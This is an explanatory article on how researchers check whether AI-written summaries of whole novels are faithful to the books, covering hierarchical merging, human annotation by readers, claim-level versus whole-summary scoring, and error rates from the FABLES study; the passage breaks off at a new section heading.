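# Checking whether AI summaries of whole books are faithful to the text

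## What makes a summary of a book faithful, and why is that hard to check?

AI models can now summarise an entire novel in a few hundred words, but some of what they write has no basis in the novel. When the language model Mixtral summarised *Divine Rivals*, a fantasy novel by Rebecca Ross, it wrote that the character Roman Kitt is under pressure from his father to join the family business. A reader who knew the book rejected this claim because Roman's father bribes people so that Roman can have his dream job. Rich fathers in fiction often want their sons to work for them, so someone who had not read *Divine Rivals* would let the claim pass. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected the example for *FABLES*, a dataset in which people check AI summaries of novels they have read.

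In this kind of work, a claim is one short statement from a summary that someone can judge on its own. It is faithful if a reader can find it in, or clearly infer it from, the source (the book or long document being summarized). This definition follows *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which counts any part of a summary that the input document doesn't support as a hallucination but accepts paraphrases and inferences.

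A summary is faithful if the book supports what it says, so a true statement can still be unfaithful. One AI summary of Hannah Grace's *Wildfire* called it the first book in its series. A reader objected that it is the second and that the book never mentions the order. A summary that gave the correct order would therefore have been true but not faithful. Maynez and colleagues found a similar case in news summaries, where a model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article gave no year. They accepted such additions if they were correct and improved the summary, but over 90% of the information that models added from outside the articles in their data was wrong. The distinction rarely arises for events inside a new novel, because the text is the only source for what a character did.

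A claim counts here as unsupported if it contradicts the book or has no basis in it. One summary said a character named Maggie had a brief affair with a doctor in Bangkok, but in the book the two are married. Another claim was that a character named Dean stirs up tension with a palace servant, but the reader found nothing in the scene that implied tension. Maynez and colleagues instead classify errors by where the wrong material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses something in the source, as when a model called Sadiq Khan, then a candidate, a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the source, and it can also contradict the source, as when a model renamed Zac Goldsmith "Nigel".

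Some claims are half right. According to one summary of a thriller, an abusive ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect because the murders were so meticulous. He does become a suspect, but because he was abusive. The reader marked this claim unfaithful, but another reader might reasonably have chosen "partial support", which Kim and colleagues offered as a separate label along with "can't verify". A study's error rate therefore depends a good deal on how it counts these middle labels.

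Coherence and content selection are easy to confuse with faithfulness. Coherence is whether a summary makes sense as a piece of writing. *SNAC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) gives an example from an OpenAI model's summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, in which Mr. Lorry and Mr. Darnay appear without introduction and a court acquits Darnay after his friend Roger Cly testifies against him. Cly's testimony and the acquittal are both in the novel, but the summary leaves out what connects them. A reader can notice this gap without opening the novel. Content selection is the choice of what to include, and it can be badly wrong even when every claim is faithful, as when a summary of a murder mystery leaves out the murder.

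### How a model summarises a book

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI puts a token at about three-quarters of an English word. The 67 novels in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models verify claims about books, average 98,587 words, or 127,324 tokens. A model's context window is the most text, in tokens, that it can take in at once. In 2021 the window of OpenAI's GPT-3 was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, the model, released in September 2026, has a window of a million tokens, enough for seven novels of average length.

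With a window that large, the simple method is to give the model the whole book and ask for a summary in one pass. Earlier models could not do this, and much of the evidence on book summaries comes from a workaround, hierarchical merging. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. A program splits the book into chunks that fit the window, each ending at the end of a sentence.
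2. The model summarises every chunk separately.
3. The model merges neighbouring summaries into one, with earlier merged summaries in the prompt as context.
4. The merging repeats, level by level, until a single summary remains.

At 2,048 tokens a chunk, the average novel above makes 63 chunks. Kim and colleagues merged summaries in pairs, which would reduce 63 summaries to 32, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. An event on the first page would go through seven rounds of rewriting to reach the final summary, counting the initial chunk summary and six merges.

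The weak point of summarizing a book in chunks is missing context. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the local passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Later steps merge the chunk summaries without access to the original text, so they cannot correct such a mistake. Including earlier summaries in the prompt gives the model some context from earlier in the book but none from later, and a mystery novel may reveal only at the end which early details mattered.

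An alternative is incremental updating, in which the model goes through the chunks in order, revising one running summary and compressing it whenever it grows too long. This gives the model the story so far as context for each new chunk, but requires more complicated instructions. Both methods are still in use. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a framework for evaluating book summaries on particular aspects of a story, applies them with chunks of about 2,048 tokens.

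Summarizing a book in one pass avoids the errors that come from merging summaries of its parts. But the summary may still be unfaithful, and the model may not even have used the whole text. When Chang and colleagues had Claude 2 summarize a multi-generational novel in chunks of 88,000 tokens, it left out the family's entire first generation.

### What a check costs

To check a summary properly, someone has to know the book. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, a meta-analysis of 190 studies, Marc Brysbaert estimates that the average silent reading speed in English is 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At roughly 250 words a minute, a 98,500-word novel takes about six and a half hours to read, not counting the time needed to check the summary's claims.

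A keyword search can settle some claims without a full reading, such as whether a summary misnames a town. But one summary of R.F. Kuang's *Yellowface* claimed that a dead writer's mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, and a reader objected that she never does. No single sentence in the book proves the reader right, and a search that finds nothing may just have used the wrong words. Claims about themes are even harder to check. One of the readers who worked for Kim and colleagues remarked that for claims about style and intent, an accurate citation would be the whole book.

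Karpinska and colleagues asked people what it would take to verify 121 pairs of true and false claims about eight novels. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs, and a longer continuous passage was enough for 39.7%. The remaining 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. Readers had written most of these claims to challenge AI models, so the share that requires whole-book reasoning could well be lower in ordinary summaries.

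Checking a summary is slow even for people who already know the book. The readers in *FABLES* had finished their novels beforehand, for pleasure, and still needed about eleven hours on average to judge five summaries of one book. That came to $40 a summary, which is affordable for a study but far too expensive for a developer who wants to test every new version of a model. This has led to interest in automatic checkers, which are programs, usually prompted language models, that label a claim or a whole summary as faithful or not.

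### How to score a checker

Suppose a batch of summaries contains 100 claims, and careful readers find 10 unsupported. An automatic checker flags 12 claims, 6 of them correctly. These numbers are invented, but a low share of unsupported claims is realistic.

| | Unsupported | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the claim | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Checker passes the claim | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

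Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 6 of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.55. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so a high score on one does little to offset a low score on the other. For example, a checker that flagged all 100 claims would have perfect recall but a precision of 10% and an F1 of 0.18.

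Plain accuracy is misleading here. The checker in the table labels 90 of 100 claims correctly, but so would one that labelled every claim faithful. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of unsupported claims labelled correctly (60% in the table) and the share of faithful claims labelled correctly (93%). The checker in the table scores 77%, and one that labels every claim faithful scores 50%, the same as guessing.

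F1 can also mislead, because one can compute it for the faithful claims, which gives 0.94 from the same table. The checker is excellent at recognising the many faithful claims but mediocre at finding the unfaithful ones, which is what people want it for.

The last measure, Cohen's kappa, is for agreement between two annotators. The rows and columns of the table now stand for two people instead of a checker and the truth. They give the same label 90% of the time, but one flags 12% of claims and the other 10%, so they would agree on 80.4% if both labelled at random at those rates. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible, which here is (0.90 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or 0.49. When two readers in *FABLES* judged the same 115 claims, they agreed on 91.3% of them, but kappa was 0.62.

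*LongNovel* (2026), a recent benchmark, tests whether models can tell if a summary of a long stretch of fiction contains errors. Half the summaries do, so guessing would again score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an older model, fell from a balanced accuracy of 0.755 on texts of about 16,000 tokens to 0.670 at 100,000. DeepSeek-v4-flash, the best single model at the longest length, scored 0.785 on the short texts and 0.83 on the longest, so longer texts do not lower every model's score. It still misjudged about one in six summaries at the longest length. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 0.90, because it is based on only 100 summaries.

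### Early attempts

The first automatic scores did not use the source text. ROUGE, introduced in 2004, counts the words and short word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. If a summary says Roman's mother where it should say his father, nearly every word still matches. In their study of news summaries, Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE matched human judgments of faithfulness less closely than entailment measures, which estimate whether the summary follows from the document.

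For books, the reference summaries came from *BookSum*, in which Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues (2021) paired public-domain novels, plays and stories from Project Gutenberg with summaries from online study guides. The dataset has 405 pairs at the level of whole books, with sources averaging about 112,885 tokens. The researchers also noticed that different guides to the same book cover much the same content in very different words, so a perfectly faithful summary can score badly on ROUGE because it is worded differently from the reference. The books are also famous, and both they and the guides have since entered the training data of later models. When Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening words of several reference summaries, it completed them.

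Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used book summaries to study how people can supervise a model on work that they cannot easily check themselves, a problem that AI safety researchers call scalable oversight. Books were a good test case because collecting training data from people who had read the entire book would have been expensive. They estimated that it would have cost over 50 times as much per example as their own method, which broke the task up so that no labeller had to read a whole novel during training. Human labellers wrote and compared summaries of short passages, and a version of GPT-3 learned from this. The labellers then judged summaries of the model's own summaries, and so on up to the whole book.

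In the project's final test, two paid labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries earned a 6, as did some human summaries, but on average the model's were clearly worse. The ROUGE results alone would have given a rather flattering picture, since on *BookSum* the project reached a ROUGE-1 score of 43.2, against 39.5 for the best earlier model that wrote its own sentences.

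The scheme can also miss unfaithful statements, because labellers judged each summary only against its direct input, which above the lowest level meant other summaries. If a chunk summary contained the false marriage proposal, a merged summary that repeated it would count as accurate. Wu and colleagues report that ratings of whole-book summaries were well below ratings of the individual steps, because the errors from every level ended up in the final text. The tree of summaries does help a person checking a suspicious statement trace it back to a passage.

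Two years later Chang and colleagues took on summaries of 100 recent books and decided not to measure faithfulness, because the sources were too long for any existing method. They measured coherence, which requires only the summary. Four proofreaders marked 1,193 confusing spans in summaries by GPT-4 and wrote down the question that each one raised, such as who a "mysterious man" was. From these came eight types of error, most often a missing detail about a person or an event. BooookScore automates the procedure. GPT-4 goes through a summary sentence by sentence, looking for the eight types, and the score is the share of sentences in which it finds none:

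score = (sentences with no error found) ÷ (all sentences)

The proofreaders accepted 78.2% of GPT-4's annotations of confusing sentences and 79.7% of the human ones. This measures only precision, because nobody determined how many confusing sentences both had missed. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, GPT-4 scored 89.1 with hierarchical merging and 82.5 with incremental updating. The proofreaders still preferred the level of detail in the incremental summaries, by 83% to 11%, and were nearly evenly split on which summaries were better overall.

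Summaries with high coherence scores still contained plain mistakes about the story. When Chang and colleagues looked closely at summaries of Janika Oza's multi-generational novel *A History of Burning*, they found faithfulness errors from every set-up. Claude 2, whose summaries were the most coherent, named the wrong woman as the mother of a character called Hari. Such a mistake doesn't lower a coherence score if the sentence is clear and grammatical. Only a comparison with the novel exposes it, so the following year Kim and colleagues turned to people who had read the books.

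## Should people judge a long summary as a whole or claim by claim?

Someone who knows the book can score a summary by rating it as a whole or by going through it claim by claim. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *LONGEVAL* and recommended judging small pieces.

One survey covered 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that tested models on datasets whose summaries averaged at least 150 words. In 73% of the papers, nobody evaluated long summaries by hand. Of the 44 papers that did include human evaluation, 37 asked people to judge whole summaries, usually by rating them on a scale or choosing the better of two. Only six had people judge sentences or smaller pieces. In 33 of the 44, several annotators judged each summary, but only 12 papers reported how well annotators agreed. For most of these papers, readers can't tell whether a summary that one person rated 4 out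 of 5 would have got a 2 from someone else.

Reporting has since improved a little. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on generating long texts, a broader field that includes dialogue and stories. About half of the papers with more than one annotator reported how well the annotators agreed, but none had calculated in advance how many judgments it needed. The share of papers in this field that used human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, according to the study's counts, which rely on language models to sort the papers.

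### Two ways to get a score

To rate a whole summary, an annotator reads the source and the summary and scores correctness, for example from 0 to 5. An annotator who finds two errors has to decide how much they matter together, and another may deduct more for the same two. Written guidelines don't fully settle this. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) still uses whole-summary ratings, and under its guidelines, a summary scores 3 out of 5 if it is mostly accurate but has one or two imprecise or weakly supported statements. A summary with two such statements would fit that description whether it made five statements in total or fifty.

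For the finer method, Krishna and colleagues split each sentence at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly produces clauses. An annotator answers yes or no for each clause, depending on whether the source supports it, and the score is the share of yes answers:

F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of clauses, and each Fᵢ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. If a summary has 20 clauses and an annotator rejects three, it scores 17 ÷ 20, or 85 on a 100-point scale. An annotator who rejects four gives it 80, and one who rejects two gives it 90. Each disputed clause moves the score by 5 points, whereas a one-step disagreement on the 0-to-5 scale moves it by 20.

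### How much more do annotators agree?

Krishna and colleagues applied both methods to the same 120 summaries. Some summarised science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset, and the others summarised biomedical articles from PubMed. People wrote some of the summaries, and older models such as BART wrote the rest. Three annotators scored every summary under each method. The table gives the average standard deviation of their scores, in points out of 100.

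| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The gain was smallest for the summaries in the third row, where the researchers stopped the models from copying six words in a row from the article.

A smaller spread matters because most evaluations aim to rank systems by their average score. The uncertainty that annotators add to an average is roughly their spread divided by the square root of the number of summaries. With one annotator and 40 SQuALITY summaries, that is 2.9 points for whole-summary ratings and 1.1 for clause ratings. Whole-summary ratings would need about 300 summaries to reach 1.1, since 40 × (18.5 ÷ 6.8)² is about 296.

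That is the most favourable case, because summaries also differ in quality and a better protocol doesn't reduce that variation. If their true quality varied by 15 points, clause judgments would roughly halve the number of summaries needed. Even that reduction can determine whether a study finds anything. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that when people choose between the outputs of two models, inconclusive results often reflect too few judgments rather than equally good models.

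The calculation also assumes that an annotator's deviations are unrelated from one summary to the next, which is false for someone who is always strict. Krishna and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling annotators separately for each summary, so their intervals are probably too narrow. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, in one dataset, accounting for raters' habits increased the best number of raters from 40 to 100.

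The two methods also used different annotators. For SQuALITY, Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary ratings from an earlier project, on a scale of 1 to 100, and hired new people who had passed a screening test to judge the clauses. Some of the difference in spread could come from the people or the scales.

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, avoided this problem by having the same people use both methods. Six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by AI models, in alternating batches of whole answers and single sentences. Their agreement on medical correctness, measured by kappa, was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 for sentences. The higher agreement on sentences supports the advice, but this version of kappa runs high when nearly every item gets the same label, and nearly every sentence was rated correct.

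Raters agreed more about relevance to the patient's question, however, when they judged whole answers (kappa 0.71) than when they judged sentences (0.32), presumably because a sentence's relevance depends on what the rest of the answer covers. Content selection in a book summary is similar, so judging it clause by clause is unlikely to help.

The choice of method can also change which system looks best. In the LONGEVAL experiment, both methods ranked the systems in the same order. But when physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study rated whole answers, answers written by other doctors scored 0.78 for correctness, while those from two AI models scored 0.92 and 0.93. With sentence-by-sentence rating, the doctors' answers scored 0.99, level with the better model. The doctors wrote shorter answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for quality.

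Annotators can still disagree when they judge smaller units. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had two groups of annotators mark the stretches of text that contained errors, and F1 between the groups was no higher than 0.34. Those annotators had to decide where each error began and ended. Krishna and colleagues' method fixes the clauses in advance, so annotators can differ only in their yes-or-no judgment of each clause.

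### Judging only some of the clauses

Yes/no judgments take time. Physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study took about 240 seconds to judge an answer as a whole and 460 seconds to judge an answer sentence by sentence. An obvious way to save time is to judge only a random sample of the clauses.

Krishna and colleagues discarded some of their clause judgments and checked whether the rest ranked the summaries in the same order. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With half the clauses, tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, so, leaving ties aside, 89% to 94.5% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. The spread between annotators grew by 30–40%, which on SQuALITY would still leave it at about half the spread of whole-summary ratings. On PubMed, whole-summary ratings had the smaller spread when compared with judgments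 of 30% of the clauses or fewer.

Bologna and colleagues got a similar result with medical answers. Scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from six, and judging three took about as long as rating the whole answer.

Sampling works less well when errors are rare. If a summary has 20 clauses and one is false, an annotator who judges a random ten has a 50% chance of missing it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but considered it minor because the models of the time made so many errors. It is a bigger problem for a model that makes one or two mistakes per summary. Judging half the clauses may be enough to compare systems over many summaries, but not to certify that a particular summary is faithful.

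Judging only half of a summary's clauses doesn't shorten the reading for someone who has to read the novel first. It would help more with judges who already know the book, like the readers in *FABLES*.

On a fixed budget, annotators can also cover more items by judging less of each one. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), people checked AI answers against cited passages. They looked only at the first passage cited for each sentence so that they could cover more topics.

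### Do highlighted passages help?

Annotators also spend time looking for evidence, and highlighting the relevant passages in the source might help. To test this, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses of human-written summaries of SQuALITY stories by swapping names or adding negations. Annotators then judged altered and unaltered summaries with no highlights, with highlights from the best of eight automatic methods, or with highlights the researchers had chosen by hand.

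Annotators were 93% accurate without highlights and 92% accurate with either automatic or hand-picked ones. The median time per clause was 41 seconds without highlights, 48 with automatic ones and 40 with hand-picked ones. Highlights did speed up work on the first five clauses of a summary, where the automatic ones cut the time per clause from 116 seconds to 85. After that, the annotators knew the story well enough to find the relevant passages themselves.

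In a questionnaire, four of five annotators said highlights helped only sometimes, mainly when a summary was mostly correct or copied the source almost word for word. This makes sense because an invented event has no matching passage to highlight. To reject a clause that describes such an event, an annotator has to search the rest of the text, and most used keyword searches. Almost all said they had to read the whole source first.

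*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), whose annotators judge summaries sentence by sentence, still uses a tool that automatically highlights passages, because finding evidence was the slowest part of the work. Annotators may stop looking once they have read the highlighted text, and Krishna and colleagues advise telling them not to rely on the highlights.

### What the average hides

The formula gives every clause the same weight, so a summary of a murder mystery loses 5 points out of 100 for naming the wrong murderer, the same as for getting the colour of a coat wrong. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an answer that says there are nine planets gets the same score as one that gives the right number but swaps Earth and Venus. A model can also raise its score by adding safe clauses. If a summary has 17 of 20 clauses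 correct, adding ten more correct ones would raise its score from 85 to 90.

Weighting claims by importance could fix some of this, but someone has to choose the weights. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives more weight to claims that appear in more of their answers. For a new novel, this method would give little weight to a plot point that most of the models overlooked. A simpler option is to sort errors by severity. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study of hospital summaries, 10 of 19 hallucinations were major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Novels have no such practical test, and Krishna and colleagues doubt that any notion of importance would hold across subjects and readers.

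A stricter alternative to averaging is to call a summary faithful only if every clause is faithful. Few long summaries would pass. If each clause had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, only 36% of 20-clause summaries would be free of errors.

Many datasets nonetheless give each summary a single label of faithful or unfaithful, supposedly by the strict rule. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue that people who give such labels call a summary faithful if it is mostly right. They had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of labelled texts, mostly summaries. In two collections, the human labels correlated better with the average of the sentence judgments than with the strict rule, whichever model did the judging. In the other two, this held for three of the five models.

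The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. In one of the two clear cases, a collection called HaluEval, summaries are labelled by how they were made, with the original reference summaries counted as faithful and altered versions as unfaithful, so the labels reveal little about how annotators judge. A manual review by Zhang and colleagues is more persuasive. They reread 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

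Even one sentence can be too large a unit to judge. Zhang and colleagues also examined 20 sentences that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models rejected some part, and confirmed an error in 9 of them. One sentence said a resolution had passed with unanimous support, but the source said only that "the ayes have it". This is a reason to split sentences into clauses, as Krishna and colleagues did.

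Splitting a summary into clauses can hide errors in how the clauses connect. If the *FABLES* claim about the ex-boyfriend and the meticulous murders is split at "because", an annotator might accept each half separately. A careful annotator could still object, since annotators see each clause within the full summary. The question of how to divide a summary also arises for automatic checkers.

Similar scores also don't prove that the labels are right. Two annotators can each reject three clauses out of 20, and so both give a score of 85, without rejecting any of the same clauses. In Krishna and colleagues' study, all three annotators gave the same answer on 82% of SQuALITY clauses and 74% of PubMed clauses, compared with 25% for random guessing. But even when all three agree, they may have missed the same error.

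Errors are easier to miss in a long book. The SQuALITY stories average about 5,200 words and the PubMed articles about 3,100, so an annotator can read either in about twenty minutes and search it again for a doubtful clause. An average novel in Karpinska and colleagues' collection is 19 times as long as a SQuALITY story. Annotators can still agree closely on long fiction. When two researchers annotated hallucinations for *LongNovel*, kappa ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several other types. But a reader checking whether a summary invented a scene cannot reread the whole novel for every clause, and so depends much more on memory.

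## What did readers find when they checked AI summaries of novels they had read?

Kim and colleagues deliberately relied on that kind of memory. They recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, asked which recent books they had read, and bought electronic copies of 26 of them. To reduce the chance that a model had been trained on the books, they chose all but two from 2023 or early 2024. The average book was 121,467 tokens long, and the longest, Rebecca Yarros's *Fourth Wing*, was twice that. Twelve of the 26 are romances and most of the others are fantasy, thrillers or mysteries, though one, David Grann's *The Wager*, is non-fiction. The results therefore mostly describe popular genre fiction, and an experimental novel might be harder for both models and readers.

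In February 2024, five models summarised every book by hierarchical merging, producing 130 summaries of roughly 450 words each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mixtral processed the text in chunks of 2,048 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo used chunks of up to 100,000 tokens and Claude 3 Opus up to 180,000, so these two often processed most or all of a novel at once.

For each of the 26 books, one reader judged all five summaries in random order for $200, or $5,200 in total. The comparison between models is more reliable than the error rates themselves, because a strict reader was strict with all five summaries.

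### From a summary to 22 claims

For example, Claude 3 Opus summarised the novel *Divine Rivals* in 14 sentences, and GPT-4 then split the summary into 22 claims. GPT-4's instructions were to make each claim understandable without the rest of the summary, using names instead of pronouns and including the time, place and cause where possible. Rewriting claims this way is called decontextualising.

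In one sentence of the summary, "she" has not heard from "him" in months and becomes a war correspondent to find him. The matching claim names Iris Winnow and her brother Forest but leaves out that she wants to find him. In another sentence, Iris and her rival Roman fall for each other through letters, not realising that they are writing to each other. The matching claim adds the word "initially", and a letter later in the summary confirms that Roman knew who Iris was while he was writing to her. A reader could fairly object to the original sentence but has less reason to object to the claim.

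Such slips seem uncommon. When Kim and colleagues checked 100 random claims against the summaries, they found nothing added or incorrect. They also looked for omissions in 20 summaries and found that about 14 of the 371 sentences had no matching claim. Most of these were empty statements, for example that the narrative unfolds with intrigue and danger.

The reader saw the claims next to the full text of the novel, which had a keyword search. For each claim, the reader chose one of four labels (faithful, unfaithful, partial support or can't verify), explained the choice and pasted in a quotation from the book where possible. After the last claim, the reader commented on the summary as a whole. The instructions asked readers to read the book closely beforehand and said they should not need to re-read it for most claims. The eleven hours mentioned earlier were an average with a standard deviation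 of more than six hours, so some readers must have been much faster than others.

The five summaries of *Divine Rivals* differ on basic facts. In Mixtral's summary, Forest has died in the war, yet Iris later searches for him. In the other four, he turns up alive. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary describes Forest as torn between protecting Iris and confronting his past actions. The reader cautiously rejected this claim: "I don't think Forest makes any real effort to confront his past actions".

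### Can the labels be trusted?

Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books, and the 91.3% agreement (kappa 0.62) mentioned earlier comes from those two. The other 24 books had only one reader each.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether readers judged claims consistently. For five randomly chosen books, they compared the first and last summaries that the reader had judged. Of the 127 claims in the first summaries, 46 had a counterpart with the same meaning in the last. In *Wildfire*, for instance, one claim was about Aurora's distress at her father's lack of interest, and its counterpart was about her struggle with his lack of attention. In all 46 pairs, the reader gave both claims the same label.

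This is good evidence that readers weren't choosing labels at random, but weaker evidence that the labels are right, since someone who misremembers a scene will probably misremember it the same way a few hours later. The 46 claims may also have been easier than average, because a statement about a novel is more likely to be true when two models make it independently than when only one does.

### How often were the models wrong?

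The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that received each label.

| Model | Faithful | Partial support | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

The models tested are now more than two years old. If partly supported claims count as errors, a typical Claude 3 Opus summary had two errors and a typical Mixtral summary had eight. If only claims labeled unfaithful count, the numbers fall to about one error in every two summaries for Claude and three per summary for Mixtral. Claude ranks first either way. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were nearly tied on faithful claims, but GPT-4 Turbo clearly had more unfaithful ones.

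Claude's lead may be partly due to its larger chunks, which left it fewer summaries to merge. But GPT-4 did at least as well as GPT-4 Turbo, even though its chunks were about a fiftieth of the size. The experiment can't show whether Claude's lead came from chunk size or from the model itself, because no model summarised the same books with both small and large chunks.

The Claude figures also leave out two books, *Same Time Next Year* and *The Guest*, for which Claude returned refusals instead of summaries. For *The Guest*, Claude had to merge a summary of the plot with one that described only a table of contents or metadata. It declined, saying that the two did not seem to belong to the same story. GPT-4 extracted claims from this reply as if it were a summary, and the reader complained that they had nothing to do with the book. Including the claims from both refusals would lower Claude's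 share of faithful claims from 91% to 89%.

The other models did not refuse in such cases, but they sometimes invented things. The electronic files included acknowledgements, author biographies and other extra pages, which affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries from each of the other four models. One reader was puzzled by claims about digital-age themes in a book that isn't set in the modern world. The claims probably came from a mention of the author's social media accounts at the end of the file. Another summary changed a character's name from Charlie to Clair, a name from the extra pages. A developer could prevent many of these errors by removing the extra pages before summarising the file.

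Readers found errors in almost all of the 130 summaries. Kim and colleagues give the number of entirely faithful summaries as five in one place and four in another. The four were two by GPT-3.5 Turbo and one each by GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. In some summaries, two-thirds of the claims were wrong or partly wrong.

Oddly, none of the four error-free summaries came from Claude. If errors fell at random, about three of Claude's 24 summaries should have been error-free, and none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. With so few summaries, Claude's zero could be bad luck, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's two are harder to explain by chance. Some books may be easier to summarise, or some readers may be more lenient. Nearly every book had only one reader, so there is no way to tell which.

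The percentages also leave out errors in the order of events. In their general comments, readers complained about the order in a third of Claude's summaries and 62% of Mixtral's. A reader of Curtis Sittenfeld's *Romantic Comedy*, for example, wanted the wedding moved closer to the end of the summary, because it happens at the end of the book. Each claim in such a summary can be faithful even though the summary as a whole gives a false idea of the story.

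### What kinds of errors did the readers find?

The readers labelled 247 claims unfaithful. Kim and colleagues set aside 42 whose explanations were unclear and sorted the remaining 205 by what the claim was about.

| Subject of the claim | Share | Example of a rejected claim | Reader's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character, place or relationship | 38.6% | The royal fae's magic appears after 25 years | They are born with it, and it reaches full strength at 25 |
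| Event | 31.5% | Maggie reunites with old friends, who are also retired spies | She does not reunite with them |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% | A love story makes Jade curious about the house | A dream does |
| Style, setting or theme | 11.2% | The narrative is non-linear, with flashbacks | It is largely linear |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | Justine feels guilty about Amy's death | She doesn't feel guilty |

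A claim could have several labels. The claim about Maggie's friends, for example, is labeled both an event and a relationship, so the percentages appear to be shares of all labels, not of claims.

Few of these errors are about names or dates, which are the easiest things to look up. Many are near misses, where the summary has the right characters and roughly the right situation but gets wrong what someone feels or why something happens. In one summary of *The Spy Coast*, Phillip Hardwicke turns out to be alive after being believed dead, but in the novel this happens to Bella Hardwicke.

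Kim and colleagues also sorted the errors by the reasoning needed to refute them. One step was enough for 36.8% of them. For example, a summary of *The Guest* placed a gathering at Victor's house, but the book states that the house is Helen's. For another 50.2%, the reader had to combine several pieces of information or argue that support was missing. One claim in this second group was that Alex and Jack, also in *The Guest*, bond over their shared experiences. The reader answered that they have none, because Jack comes from a wealthy, privileged home and the little the book reveals of Alex's life is nothing like his.

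Readers identified the remaining errors through subjective judgment (7.2%) or with information from outside the book (5.7%). In about a fifth of all cases, they simply found nothing in the book to support the claim. One summary described Maggie as a skilled assassin as well as a former intelligence officer, and the reader found no basis for the assassin claim.

Of the 12 Claude errors that Kim and colleagues analysed, eight required only one step to refute, while most of GPT-4's required more. Claude was the better model, so these results give no reason to think that better models' mistakes are always harder to find, though 12 errors are too few to settle the matter.

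### Why quotations often fall short

Readers supplied quotations, averaging about 150 words, for 3,051 of the 3,158 claims. When Kim and colleagues examined the evidence for rejected claims, they found that it covered every part of the reader's reasoning only a little over half the time. Where quotations were missing, the reader had often found nothing relevant in the book.

Even a relevant quotation may be of little use to someone who hasn't read the novel, because passages from the middle of a scene tend to use "he" and "she" where decontextualised claims use the characters' names. The reader would have to quote a much longer passage to include the names.

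Claims about themes are harder to support with quotations, because a single passage can show that a subject comes up in a novel but not that the novel is about it. One reader had to find support for the claim that a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism". The reader knew at once whether it was true but struggled to choose a quotation, because the theme was mostly implicit. Another reader could have used 20 or 30 quotations for one very general claim.

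As a result, an outsider who doubts a label can read the explanation and the quotation, but often has to read the novel to be sure. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is also much of the reason automatic checkers have trouble with these claims.

### Do errors gather at the end?

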